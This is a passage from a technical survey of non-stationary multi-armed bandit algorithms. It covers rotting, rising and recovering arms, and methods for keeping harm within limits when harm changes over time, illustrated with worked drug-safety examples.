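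The extra plays of all K arms add up to at most T. If we take the square root of each arm's number of extra plays, the sum of these roots is largest when every arm has T/K extra plays, which gives K√(T/K) = √(KT). The regret is therefore of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, as with fixed arms. A single large drop in an arm's reward can add to this, but only by an amount proportional to K times the size of the drop.

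The earlier algorithm in *Rotting Bandits*, by Levine and colleagues, used one fixed window w and had a regret bound of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). A rough calculation gives the same rate. After a drop, old rewards can distort the estimates for about w plays of each arm, which adds about Kw to the regret. Noise leaves an error of about 1/√w in every round, which adds about T/√w. The two terms are equal at w = (T/K)^(2/3), where each is K^(1/3) T^(2/3). FEWA and RAW-UCB avoid this compromise by using short windows for large drops and long ones for small differences.

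For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the old rate is 585 and the new rate is 141, ignoring constant factors. The full FEWA bound for σ = 0.5 is about 2,900.

RAW-UCB also works for restless rotting arms. Up to logarithmic factors, it has the best possible rates for L segments and for a variation budget V. The user doesn't need to know L, V, T or whether the arms are rested or restless. It fails on the mixture of rested and restless arms described earlier, as every learner does. For restless arms, the worst-case rates are the same as when rewards can also rise, but RAW-UCB is much simpler than the algorithms for that case. According to *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, the leading term in the guarantee for AdSwitch is 56 times as large as the one for RAW-UCB.

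### Declines are visible and improvements are not

If the arm that the learner is playing gets worse, the learner sees its rewards fall. If an arm it is not playing gets worse, the learner loses nothing unless it returns to that arm because the old record makes it look too good, and then it finds out after a few plays. An unplayed arm that gets better can cause a larger loss, because its old record makes it look too bad and the learner may stay away for a long time, losing reward in every round.

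RAW-UCB assumes that no arm can improve, so it does not need the forced plays that most of the methods in the previous section use to detect improvement in rejected arms. It also avoids the trade-off that Garivier and Moulines found, in which logarithmic regret on arms with fixed means implies high regret after some change. Their argument requires a rejected arm to improve unnoticed, which cannot happen under this assumption. RAW-UCB has regret of order log T within each segment in which the means stay constant.

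RAW-UCB loses this advantage if arms can improve, and its regret can then grow almost in proportion to T. For example, news articles may lose clicks all evening and regain them in the morning, but RAW-UCB cannot detect that an article it has stopped showing has recovered.

### RAW-UCB in experiments

The first test in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* used two rested arms, 10,000 rounds and noise with a standard deviation of 1. One arm's mean reward stayed at 0. The other arm's mean reward started above 0 and fell to the same distance below 0 after 2,500 plays. The researchers tried 30 sizes of drop between 0.001 and 10 and averaged the results over 2,000 runs.

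With α = 4 for both algorithms, RAW-UCB had about a quarter of FEWA's regret at every size of drop. With the best α for each, about 1.4 for RAW-UCB and 0.06 for FEWA, their average regrets were much closer, but FEWA's varied more from run to run. This tuning reduced RAW-UCB's noise allowance by a factor of 1.7 and FEWA's by 8.2. The α = 5 used in FEWA's regret bound is cautious. If two arms have observed averages of 0.3 and 0.5 at round 2,000, with σ = 0.5, FEWA needs a window of about 1,900 plays to drop the worse arm. With α = 0.06 it needs about 23, so a few unlucky rewards can eliminate a good arm.

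EXP3.S did very badly when the drop was large, because it plays every arm at least 1% of the time at this horizon and each of those plays then loses a lot of reward. A learner with a GLR test and no forced plays did very well for drops between 0.1 and 4. It missed smaller drops, and after larger ones it wasted plays because it restarted the arm's record.

Methods that forget at a fixed rate have a different problem with rested arms. Seznec and colleagues tested discounted and sliding-window UCB on ten such arms over 25,000 rounds, with settings chosen for the test. Both methods kept returning to poor arms, even though those arms could not have changed while unplayed. Slower forgetting would have reduced these visits but made the methods react too slowly to sudden drops.

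The second test of RAW-UCB used clicks on Yahoo! news from May 2009. The researchers used data from 6 pm to 6 am on eight days, when click rates tended to fall, and kept the 10 to 13 articles that were available throughout. They did not force the click rates to fall steadily. RAW-UCB with α = 1.4 had lower regret than FEWA and EXP3.S on all eight days, and about the same regret as the GLR method. It was much faster than the GLR method, as these average computing times show.

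| Algorithm | Seconds, lowest to highest day |
|---|---|
| RAW-UCB, each window twice the last | 33–47 |
| RAW-UCB, each window 1.1 times the last | 64–91 |
| EXP3.S | 53–77 |
| FEWA, α = 0.06 | 115–223 |
| GLR method without forced plays | 560–2,421 |

These versions of RAW-UCB and FEWA save time by checking only windows of increasing length instead of every possible window. The researchers had chosen α using the simulated arms, so the Yahoo! result is better evidence that α = 1.4 works elsewhere. But they also chose hours in which the main assumption roughly held, so the test provides little evidence about performance over a full day.

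### Rising arms

For a rising arm, past rewards understate the next one, and the best arm can look like the worst until the learner has played it many times. Suppose two arms have noiseless rewards. Arm A always gives 0.5. Arm B gives 0.001 on its first play, 0.002 on its second and so on, reaching 0.9 on its 900th play and staying there. Over 10,000 rounds, always playing B earns about 8,595 and always playing A earns 5,000. But B gives less than A on each of its first 499 plays. UCB1 plays B only about 70 times and earns about 4,970, a regret of roughly 3,600.

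With rested rising arms, the best policy is to choose one arm and never switch, even if two arms are identical. Suppose each of two arms gives a reward of n/1,000 on its nth play. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that plays only one arm earns about 500, but one that splits its plays equally earns about 250, because neither arm's reward rises above 0.5. With restless rising arms, the best policy is again to play the arm with the highest reward in each round.

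*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for rested rising arms without a further assumption. If one play can raise an arm's reward by as much as 1, any learner has regret of at least about T/12 over T plays on some two-armed problem, even without noise. An arm that has given nothing for 1,000 plays may give 1 from the next play on, or it may stay at 0 forever. The learner loses too much if it keeps playing an arm that never improves, or if it gives up on one that was about to improve.

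Their remedy is to assume diminishing returns, also called concavity: each play raises an arm's reward by no more than the play before did. The latest increase then limits all future ones. Their algorithm R-ed-UCB uses this to estimate what an arm would give if the learner had played it in all t rounds so far. If the learner has actually played it n times, the noiseless estimate is

latest reward + (t − n) × latest increase.

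The learner plays the arm with the highest estimate. In the example, B's estimate after two plays is 0.002 + (t − 2) × 0.001 = 0.001t. The learner plays A until B's estimate exceeds 0.5 at round 501, then plays B for the rest of the run. This replaces 498 plays of B at 0.9 with plays of A at 0.5, so the regret is 498 × 0.4, or about 199.

Noise makes the increases much harder to estimate. R-ed-UCB then compares the last h rewards with the h before them, where h is a fixed fraction of n, and adds a bonus of

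σ(t − n + h − 1)√(10 ln(1/δ)/h³).

The learner extrapolates over t − n plays, which multiplies any error in the estimated increase by t − n, so the bonus can be huge. With σ = 0.1, δ = 1/t² and h = n/4, an arm with 100 plays at round 1,000 has a bonus of about 8.7, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1. At that stage the bonus outweighs the estimates, so the algorithm plays all arms about equally often.

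The regret bound has a part of order T^(2/3), which comes from noise, and a part that depends on how long the arms keep improving. If improvement fades quickly, the total is of order T^(2/3). If an arm gains 1/T on every play, it still satisfies the assumption of diminishing returns, but the second part is of order T and the bound is useless. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) confirms that this assumption is not enough in general to keep regret below order T. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) does without the assumption and measures difficulty by the number of plays the best arm needs before its average exceeds the other arms' averages. In the example, B needs 1,012 plays.

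In experiments, R-ed-UCB had a clear advantage only on some problems. With 15 simulated arms and 200,000 rounds, it came second to a sliding-window version of Thompson sampling, a rule that plays each arm with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being best. On a two-arm problem where the better arm's advantage appears only late, R-ed-UCB matched the other methods for about 20,000 rounds and then clearly outperformed them. It also had the lowest regret when choosing among seven programs that learned to classify film reviews while in use, though individual learning curves don't always rise steadily or with diminishing returns.

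### Linear growth

Amichay and Mansour (2025), in *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift*, study the case that R-ed-UCB's bound does not cover, in which each arm's mean reward grows by a constant amount per play. Their basic algorithm estimates a straight line for each arm and then commits to one:

1. Play every arm 2M times.
2. For each arm, average the first M rewards and the last M rewards. The difference, divided by M, estimates the growth per play.
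3. Extend each arm's line over the remaining rounds and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Play the arm with the highest predicted total until the end.

Exploration costs up to about 2KM if rewards are at most 1. The error in the estimated growth is about 1/M^(3/2), and it leads to an error of order T²/M^(3/2) in the predicted total. The two terms have the same order when M is about T^(4/5)/K^(2/5), and the regret is then of order

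T^(4/5) K^(3/5),

up to a logarithmic factor. Amichay and Mansour prove a matching lower bound, so a learner that keeps adjusting its choices cannot improve on this rate. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, it gives about 2,400, compared with 141 for fixed or rotting arms. The algorithm spends nearly half of the rounds on exploration.

The regret is high because each play of the wrong rising arm leaves the learner with one fewer play of the best arm at the end of the run, when that arm's reward is highest. With fixed arms, a play of the wrong arm loses only the gap between the two arms' rewards. In the lower-bound construction, the rewards of two arms grow at almost the same rate, from near 0 to near 1. The learner needs about T^(4/5) plays to tell the arms apart, and each play of the wrong one loses a reward close to 1.

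For restless arms with linear growth, this loss disappears because the best arm improves while the learner tries the others. *Regret Bounds in Rising Rested Multi-Arm Bandit with Linear Drift Models* (Amichay, 2024) bounds the regret in that case by order K√T or better, up to logarithmic factors. In the same example, K√T is about 200.

### Rising arms with an unknown horizon

FEWA and RAW-UCB don't need the horizon as an input, because the greedy policy is best for rotting arms at any horizon. For rising arms, the best choice can depend on when the run ends. Amichay and Mansour show this with two noiseless arms. Suppose arm 1 always gives 1, and arm 2 gives 0.001n on its nth play. Over T rounds, always playing arm 1 earns T, and always playing arm 2 earns about 0.0005T². Arm 1 is therefore better for runs of up to about 2,000 rounds, and arm 2 is better for longer ones.

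Now consider any learner after 1,000 rounds.

- If it has played arm 1 fewer than 500 times, suppose the run ends there. It has earned at most about 625, while always playing arm 1 would have earned 1,000. Its regret is at least 375.
- If it has played arm 1 at least 500 times, suppose the run continues to round 3,000. Even if it plays only arm 2 from now on, it earns at most about 3,625, while always playing arm 2 would have earned about 4,500. Its regret is at least 875.

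In both cases the learner's regret is more than T/4. Making arm 2 grow more slowly extends the example to any T, so regret is proportional to T. This holds even if the learner knows both formulas, so more data would not help. The user therefore has to decide how long the choice will matter before using a method for rising arms. For example, a hospital that expects to replace a technique within a year should not judge it by the results it would give after ten years.

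### Recovering arms

Some arms get worse with use and recover with rest. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) describes people who get used to an action they receive often, so its reward falls with each repetition. Recovering arms are neither rotting nor rising, and RAW-UCB can underestimate an arm that has recovered since its last play.

*NeurWIN* (2021) uses a simple model in which an arm's reward depends only on z, the number of rounds since its last play:

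reward = θ₀(1 − e^(−θ₁z)).

The constant θ₀ is the reward after a long rest, and θ₁ is the speed of recovery. If θ₀ = 1 and θ₁ = 0.2, the recovering arm gives 0.18 one round after its last play, 0.33 after two and 0.70 after six. If a second arm always gives 0.3, a greedy learner plays the recovering arm every second round, as soon as it gives more than 0.3, and earns about 0.315 per round on average. A learner that plays it every fifth or sixth round earns about 0.366. So the learner has to plan ahead even when the rewards are known and there is no noise.

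Planning gets harder with more recovering arms. If one arm is best played every second round and another every third, both will sometimes be due in the same round. A full plan must consider all the arms' waiting times together. With ten arms and 20 possible waiting times each, there are about 10¹³ combinations, so listing them all is feasible only for a few arms. *NeurWIN* treats recovering arms as restless projects in Whittle's sense and trains a neural network to approximate his index, which scores each arm separately. Planning for restless projects in general is PSPACE-hard, though that result alone does not prove that planning for recovering arms is equally hard.

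If the user knows the form of the recovery curve, old observations still help estimate fixed constants such as θ₀ and θ₁. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) uses a model of this kind, in which an arm's expected reward depends on a fixed parameter and on a state that evolves from an unknown starting point. The paper bounds the expected loss in one round by the width of the chosen arm's confidence interval, plus a term for the chance that some arm's true mean lies outside its interval. The loss is measured against the best action in the learner's current situation. In the example above, the greedy learner has no loss by this measure, although it earns less than the learner that waits.

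### Harm that grows with use

A harm that grows with use, such as a side effect that builds up over repeated doses, behaves like a rotting reward with the sign reversed. A user who only wants to minimise harm can give RAW-UCB the negative of harm as its reward. Total harm then exceeds the lowest achievable total by order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. For two arms and 10,000 patients, this is about 141 extra injuries, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. If the lowest achievable total is itself above the harm limit, even a learner with zero regret would exceed the limit.

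A bound on lost reward does not limit harm. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. A's injury rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each use. A learner that gives A to 1,000 patients has no regret in cures, but it causes about 270 injuries. A 5% limit on the injury rate would allow 50.

The overestimation property also reverses when harm can only grow. Apart from noise, the recent average is then at most the next harm. After 61 uses of drug A, the average injury rate over the last 40 uses is about 4.0%, but the next patient's risk is 5.05%. The average therefore makes the drug look safe when its risk is already over the limit.

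The average minus a noise allowance is still a valid lower bound on the next harm. If it is above the limit, the user can drop the arm for good, because its harm will not come down again. But with the noise allowance above, a window of 250 patients and an error probability of 5%, the bound passes 5% only after 32 injuries.

Showing that an arm is still safe requires an upper bound on its next harm, and therefore a limit on how fast harm can grow. If harm rises by at most d per use, the next harm is at most d(h + 1)/2 above the average of the last h harms, apart from noise. For drug A with h = 40, this adds 1.025 percentage points to the average and gives the correct 5.05%. Diminishing returns would also provide an upper bound, as in R-ed-UCB, but a harm that builds up in the body may accelerate instead.

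Unlike a rested arm, a restless arm can become more harmful while it is not being played, and the learner finds out only when it tries the arm again. A few plays of an arm that has become worse lose little reward, but when harm is at stake, they can injure patients before the learner has enough data to stop.

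## Keeping an estimate of harm up to date

A learner can stay within a harm limit only if it has an accurate estimate of each arm's current harm, and that estimate is hard to keep accurate for four reasons. An average of past harm lags behind rising harm. An arm that the learner avoids produces no new data. Harmful events are often so rare that even a long record contains few of them. Finally, the extra plays that would improve the estimate can injure people.

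### An arm whose harm keeps rising

Suppose the learner plays one arm in every round, the probability of a harmful event in round t is 0.01 + 0.001t, and the harm limit is 0.05. The arm reaches the limit in round 40. The expected number of harmful events up to then is

40 × 0.01 + 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.22.

There is a 29% chance that no harmful event has occurred by then, and a 65% chance that at most one has. So when the arm becomes unsafe, its record usually still looks like that of a safe arm.

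After t rounds, the expected full-history average is 0.01 + 0.001(t + 1)/2. It reaches 0.05 after round 79 and exceeds it after round 80, when the true harm is 0.09. In rounds 41 to 80, the expected number of harmful events is 2.82, while the limit allows 2. For a clinic that treats 100 patients per round, that is 282 expected injuries instead of 200.

Forgetting old observations helps only a little here. The earlier formula gives a best window of about 36 rounds, which leaves a lag of about 0.02 and noise of about 0.04. Together these errors exceed the limit.

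### Too few events to learn from

*Best arm identification in rare events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies arms that rarely give a reward, such as online adverts with a click rate of about one in a thousand. It uses the fact that the number of rare events in a long run of plays nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which is also true of rare harms. A Poisson count's standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so estimating a harm rate to within about 10% takes about 100 harmful events. That means 2,000 plays at a rate of 5%, or 100,000 plays at a rate of 0.1%.

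If an arm has been played n times without causing harm, and its harm rate is constant, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/n, because an arm with that rate would have only a 5% chance of causing no harm in n plays. It therefore takes about 60 harmless plays to show that the rate is below 0.05, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.001.

If harm can drift, even an endless clean record has limited value. The following argument does not come from a published source. Suppose harm can rise by at most d per round and now stands at x. It was then at least x − d one round ago, at least x − 2d two rounds ago, and so on. Over the last x/d rounds, the expected number of harmful events was therefore at least about x²/(2d). A clean record contradicts this at 95% confidence only if the number is above 3, so a clean record cannot rule out a current harm of

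x = √(6d).

If the learner plays the arm in only a share q of the rounds, this becomes √(6d/q).

| Largest rise in harm per round | Lowest provable limit, arm played every round | Arm played every tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.24 |
| 0.0005 | 0.055 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| 0.00001 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

The harm from the arm in the previous example rises by 0.001 per round. A user who knew only that the harm could change by at most this much per round could never have shown with 95% confidence that it was below 0.05, even if no patient had ever been injured.

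### An arm that the learner has stopped playing

Suppose the learner has estimated an arm's harm at 0.02 from 400 observations, taken while the harm was constant. It then stops playing the arm, whose harm may now drift by up to 0.0005 per round. The harm limit is 0.10.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent outcomes between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. Adding the largest possible drift gives an upper bound on harm after u unplayed rounds:

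upper bound = p + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + du,

where p is the estimate, n the number of observations, δ the error probability and d the drift limit. This formula is a derivation from Hoeffding's inequality, not a published result about bandits. With 95% confidence, the bound is

0.02 + 0.061 + 0.0005u.

It is 0.0997 after 37 rounds and 0.1002 after 38, so the learner can rely on the old data for about 37 rounds. In general, the data expire after

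(limit − p − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))) / d

rounds.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when harm is rare, because the bound must hold even for the largest possible variance. For 8 harmful events in 400 plays, an exact binomial bound is about 0.036, compared with 0.081 from Hoeffding's inequality, and it extends the period from 37 rounds to about 128. The difference is greater when the user needs many bounds to hold at once. With ten arms, each estimated ten times, a total error probability of 5% requires δ = 0.0005 for each bound. The Hoeffding bound is then above the limit immediately, while the exact bound still allows about 90 rounds.

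Both calculations assume that harm stayed constant during the 400 observations. If the learner played the arm once per round and harm could also drift by 0.0005 per round during that period, the average might be 0.10 below the current harm, so the learner could not rely on it for even one round.

Zhang proves a related bound for rewards that drift while the learner observes them. The error in the average of the observed rewards is at most a noise allowance plus twice the total drift over the period in which they were observed. Half of the drift term covers the error from outdated observations, and the other half covers the effect of drift on the noise allowance, which the learner estimates from the same data.

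### Why past data cannot rule out a jump

Without a limit on jumps in harm, no amount of past data can show that an unplayed arm is still safe. Suppose arm A always has a harm of 0.02, while arm B has the same harm through the learner's last observation, after which its harm jumps to 0.5. The two arms produce the same data, so any rule is as likely to declare B safe as A.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) studies how to satisfy a changing constraint in every round. It assumes that, for every action, the constraint changes by at most a fixed amount per round. According to the paper, a large abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee without this assumption.

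The drift limit has to come from knowledge of the application, such as how quickly a drug can build up in the body. Even if harm never moved by more than 0.0005 per round in the log, it could still move faster later. A user who cannot rule out jumps but knows that they are rare can add the chance of one to the error probability. With a 0.1% chance of a jump in each round, the chance of at least one in 37 rounds is about 3.6%, which raises the total error probability from 5% to just under 9%.

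### Optimism and pessimism about harm

A learner that is as optimistic about harm as UCB is about reward plays any arm whose lower bound on harm is within the limit. It can keep playing a dangerous arm until it has enough data to raise that bound above the limit, and people are injured in the meantime.

A pessimistic learner plays an arm only if the upper bound on the arm's harm is within the limit. A new arm has an upper bound of 1, so the learner never tries it, even though 60 plays without harm could show that its harm is below 0.05. The avoided arm in the example has the same problem after round 37. The learner collects no data on it, so its upper bound keeps rising even if its harm falls to zero, and the learner may avoid it forever. By contrast, an optimistic learner that underestimates an arm's harm will play the arm and collect the data that correct the estimate.

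### How many unsafe plays elimination takes

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) takes the optimistic approach and counts the resulting harm. Each play either causes a harmful event or does not, with a fixed probability for each arm. The learner starts with all arms and permanently eliminates those it finds unsafe.

If the harm limit is zero, the learner drops an arm after its first harmful event. It drops an arm with a harm probability of 2% after 50 plays on average. The expected number of unsafe plays is at most the sum of 1/p over the unsafe arms, where p is each arm's harm probability.

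If the limit c is above zero, a single event proves little, so the learner keeps a score for each arm. The score compares how well the data fit a harm of c with how well they fit a slightly lower harm of c − ε:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. After a harmful event, add ln(c/(c − ε)).
3. After a harmless play, subtract ln((1 − c + ε)/(1 − c)).
4. Eliminate the arm when its score reaches ln(1/α).

The probability of mistakenly eliminating an arm with a harm of at most c − ε is at most α. With c = 0.05, ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, a harmful event adds 0.51 to the running total, a harmless play subtracts 0.021, and the threshold is 3.0. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of this work, expresses the test as a limit on the number of bad outcomes. With these settings, the learner eliminates an arm once it has caused at least 5.6 + 0.039n harmful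 events in n plays, for example 10 in 100 or 26 in 500.

For each unsafe arm, the 2021 paper bounds the expected number of plays before elimination by

1 + ln(1/α) / [c ln(c/(c − ε)) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − c + ε))],

which is 522 here. This bound is too low, because it leaves out how far the last harmful event can push the score past the threshold. As ε approaches c, the formula falls to one play. But the paper also shows that the test then waits for the first harmful event, which takes 1/p plays on average. The bound can be repaired by replacing ln(1/α) with ln(1/α) + ln(c/(c − ε)) and dropping the 1, which gives 610 plays.

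An arm just above the limit therefore takes 521 to 610 plays to eliminate on average, and causes 26 to 31 harmful events. An arm with a harm of 12% takes 70 to 82 plays and causes 8 to 10. The user can reduce these numbers by raising α or ε, but the learner then eliminates more safe arms. Castellano and colleagues observed this trade-off in simulations with 1,000 arms, about half of them unsafe.

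Some of these tests are unnecessary. In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) look for the arm with the highest reward among those within a harm limit, again with fixed arms and a learner that may sample unsafe ones. The number of samples needed to classify an arm as safe or unsafe grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance from the limit, so an arm 0.01 away needs about 25 times as many as one 0.05 away. Their method avoids much of this sampling because it doesn't measure an arm's harm precisely once another arm is known to be safe and clearly better.

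### Why permanent elimination fails when harm changes

Permanent elimination keeps an arm out even after its harm has fallen. It also reacts slowly when a safe arm becomes dangerous, because each harmless play lowers the arm's score and the score has no minimum. In the earlier example, an arm's harm rises from 2% to 12% after 1,000 plays, by which time its score, with the settings above, has fallen to about −10. Eliminating the arm then takes about 307 more plays, with about 37 injuries. A test that starts at the change takes about 70 plays.

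The user could stop the score from falling below zero, as CUSUM does. That would remove most of the delay, but every arm with some harm would eventually reach the threshold by chance. If elimination were permanent, the learner would eventually lose all but the perfectly harmless arms.

Eliminated arms therefore need a way to return. Krishnamurthy and Gopalan (2021), in *On Slowly-varying Non-stationary Bandits*, provide one for rewards with an algorithm called SnoozeIt. It alternates between two arms until one is clearly better, then sets the worse arm aside until the ranking could have changed. If the comparison took τ rounds and means move by at most d per round, the worse arm returns

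(2/d) √(ln(T)/τ)

rounds after the comparison began. With T = 10,000, d = 0.0001 and τ = 1,000, this is 1,919 rounds, so the learner leaves the arm out for another 919. If this time has already passed when the comparison ends, the algorithm starts a new comparison immediately. Without drift, the formula gives an infinite time and elimination is permanent.

A similar calculation for harm gives the earliest round in which an eliminated arm could be safe again. If its harm is at least 0.08, the limit is 0.05 and harm changes by at most 0.0005 per round, the arm cannot become safe in fewer than 60 rounds. After that it may be safe, or its harm may have risen to 0.11 or more.

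### Data from outside the learner's own plays

The safest way to update an estimate of harm is to use data from plays the learner did not make. For example, other hospitals may still use a drug that this one avoids. If they treat five patients with it per round and share their records, q is 5 in the earlier formula. For d = 0.0005, a clean record can then show that harm is below about 0.024. However, if harm in the other hospitals' patients may differ from harm in this hospital's patients by up to 0.02, the user has to add 0.02 to the bound. The user also has to correct for missing reports.

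Data on the arms in use can sometimes provide information about the others. If a contaminated ingredient affects every drug from one supplier, reactions to one drug are a warning about the rest. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) applies this idea to rewards. Its algorithm does not need to know how fast rewards drift, but its guarantee under change applies only to global changes, which affect the arms together. Data on the other drugs would not reveal a side effect specific to one avoided drug.

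Simulation also avoids injuries during testing, but its accuracy depends on the model. A million simulated plays reduce the noise allowance to about 0.001. But if the simulator's harm rate may differ from the real one by 0.03, the upper bound on harm must include that 0.03 no matter how many plays are simulated. A simulator calibrated before a change also reproduces the old level of harm. Simulation is therefore more useful for ruling out arms that look dangerous than for proving an arm is safe.

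### Scheduled probes

The learner can instead play an avoided arm at regular intervals. Rearranging the formula for a clean record gives the smallest share of rounds that could keep the arm's upper bound at or below a limit c:

q = 6d/c².

For the avoided arm, with d = 0.0005 and c = 0.10, probes must take up at least 30% of all rounds, even if none of them causes harm. If the arm's true harm is 0.02, probes at this rate cause about 60 harmful events in 10,000 rounds. If the limit c is 0.05, the formula gives 120%, so no schedule with one play per round is enough. Probes are practical when drift is slow. With d = 0.00005 and c = 0.10, the minimum share is 3%.

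Checking the outcome of every play is sometimes impractical. A hospital may have to telephone patients to learn about late reactions, and may have time to call only one in ten. Li and Li (2025) study this problem for rewards in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*. The learner plays an arm in every round but can check the outcome in only B of the T rounds.

Their algorithm spreads about half the checks over blocks of different lengths, so that long periods without data are unlikely. It adds more checks when it has used fewer than a steady pace would require. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret, or lost reward, is of order (KV)^(1/3) T/B^(1/3), which is the best possible rate. For two arms, T = 10,000 and V = 1, cutting the checks by 90%, from 10,000 to 1,000, about doubles this rate, from 585 to 1,260. The result does not limit how much harm occurs between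 checks.

### Widening the bounds as data age

The formula for the avoided arm is an example of a drift-inflated bound, which becomes wider in every round without new data. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, apply this idea to many related options at once. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar options at nearby times tend to have similar values. In each round it updates the range of plausible safety values for every option:

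1. Widen the previous range at both ends by the most that safety can change in one round.
2. Keep only the part that also agrees with the model's latest estimate.
3. Treat an option as safe only if the low end of the range leaves a margin for further change.

The set of options that the algorithm classifies as safe can shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty. An older method, SafeOpt, does not account for change over time. In a simulated example, it kept classifying its starting option as safe after that option had become unsafe.

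The researchers also tested both methods on a model of three gas compressors with changing demand. TVSafeOpt wrongly classified 73.9% fewer unsafe options as safe than SafeOpt did, but it covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region and had 74.9% higher regret. It still misclassified some unsafe options, although the theorem guarantees safety with high probability when its assumptions hold. One assumption is a known limit on how fast safety can change, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to estimate in practice.

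A user can work out from a drift-inflated bound when old data expire, but the bound does not supply new data to replace them. In the avoided-arm example, a pessimistic learner may still play the arm and collect new data for about 37 rounds. After that, it can readmit the arm only with evidence from elsewhere.

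## Limiting total harm over many rounds

A user can limit the harm in each round or the total harm over many rounds. A limit on the total is easier to meet because a learner that causes too much harm for a while can make up for it later by choosing safer arms, though whether this is acceptable depends on the kind of harm.

### Violation and positive violation

Let hₜ be the mean harm of the arm that the learner plays in round t, and let c be the harm limit. Then

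violation = Σₜ (hₜ − c),

positive violation = Σₜ max(0, hₜ − c).

The two measures can differ even over four rounds. Here the limit is 0.05.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Harm minus limit | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Harm above limit only | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Plain violation can be zero, and its running total can stay at or below zero, even when half of the rounds exceed the limit. In *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints*, Guo, Zhu and Liu (2022) give an example with 500 unsafe rounds out of 1,000 and conclude that plain violation is the wrong measure for safety-critical uses.

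Positive violation can also miss unsafe plays if the learner randomises. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) calculate it from the average harm of the learner's mix of arms, not the harm of the arm it draws. If a learner chooses with equal probability between arms with harms of 0.01 and 0.09, the mix has an average harm of 0.05 and a positive violation of zero, yet about half of the patients get the drug with a harm of 0.09. Stradi and colleagues chose this definition because even the best permitted mix could otherwise have a positive violation proportional to the horizon T.

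### Putting a price on harm

The standard way to limit violation is the primal-dual method. The learner keeps a price λ on harm, which starts at zero, and repeats these steps in every round:

1. Give each arm a score equal to its estimated reward minus λ times its estimated harm.
2. Play the arm with the highest score.
3. Add μ × (harm − limit) to the price, where μ is a step size that the user sets. If the result is negative, set the price to zero.

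The price therefore rises after unsafe rounds and falls after safe ones. Suppose arm A has reward 0.6 and harm 0.10, arm B has reward 0.5 and harm 0.02, the limit is 0.05 and μ is 10. Without noise, the first six rounds are as follows.

| Round | Price | Score of A | Score of B | Arm played | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | A | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.490 | A | +0.5 |
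| 3 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.480 | A | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.450 | 0.470 | B | −0.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.480 | 0.476 | A | +0.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.430 | 0.466 | B | −0.3 |

In the long run the learner plays A in three of every eight rounds. Its average harm is then exactly 0.05 and its average reward is 0.5375, the most any mix within the limit can earn.

The price also bounds the total violation. It changes by at least μ × (harm − limit) each round, so the total violation is at most the final price divided by μ. In the example, the learner plays A only while the price is below 1.25, so the price stays below 1.75 and the total violation below 0.175, however long the run. But A's harm is twice the limit every time the learner plays it, so the positive violation of the arms played adds up to about 188 over 10,000 rounds.

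Real harms are often yes-or-no events, which makes a large step size impractical. With μ = 10, one injury adds 9.5 to the price and each harmless play subtracts 0.5, so a single injury can stop the learner from playing A for about 17 rounds. Theoretical guarantees are proved for much smaller steps, of order 1/√T. But with μ = 0.01, the price takes 2,500 rounds to reach 1.25, and the learner plays A throughout that time, so the expected number of injuries is 125 above the limit.

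Noise alone can make some violation unavoidable. According to *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026), guaranteeing regret of order √T on every problem can require a worst-case violation of order σ√(T log T), where σ is the size of the noise, even if the constraint never changes. For injuries at a rate of 5% and T = 10,000, this violation is about 66, ignoring constants.

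### How the price lags behind rising harm

The penalty for harm responds only to harm that has already occurred. Suppose the learner has two arms and always knows the current harm of each exactly. The first is the arm from the previous section, whose harm rises by 0.001 per round and reaches the limit of 0.05 in round 40. The second has a constant harm of 0.02 and a reward 0.1 lower than the first. Let μ be 1.

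The penalty weight on harm stays at zero until round 40 and then starts to rise. The learner keeps playing the first arm through round 90, when that arm's harm is 0.10. By then the positive violation is about 1.28, but the violation is only about 0.50, because harm below the limit in the first 40 rounds offsets some of the later excess. The learner then plays the safer arm for three rounds, which lowers the penalty weight enough that the learner returns to the first arm in round 94, when its harm is 0.104.

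The learner's estimates are perfect, so the price causes the whole delay. With μ = 10, the learner first switches in round 61, after a positive violation of 0.21. The delay would be longer if the estimates also lagged.

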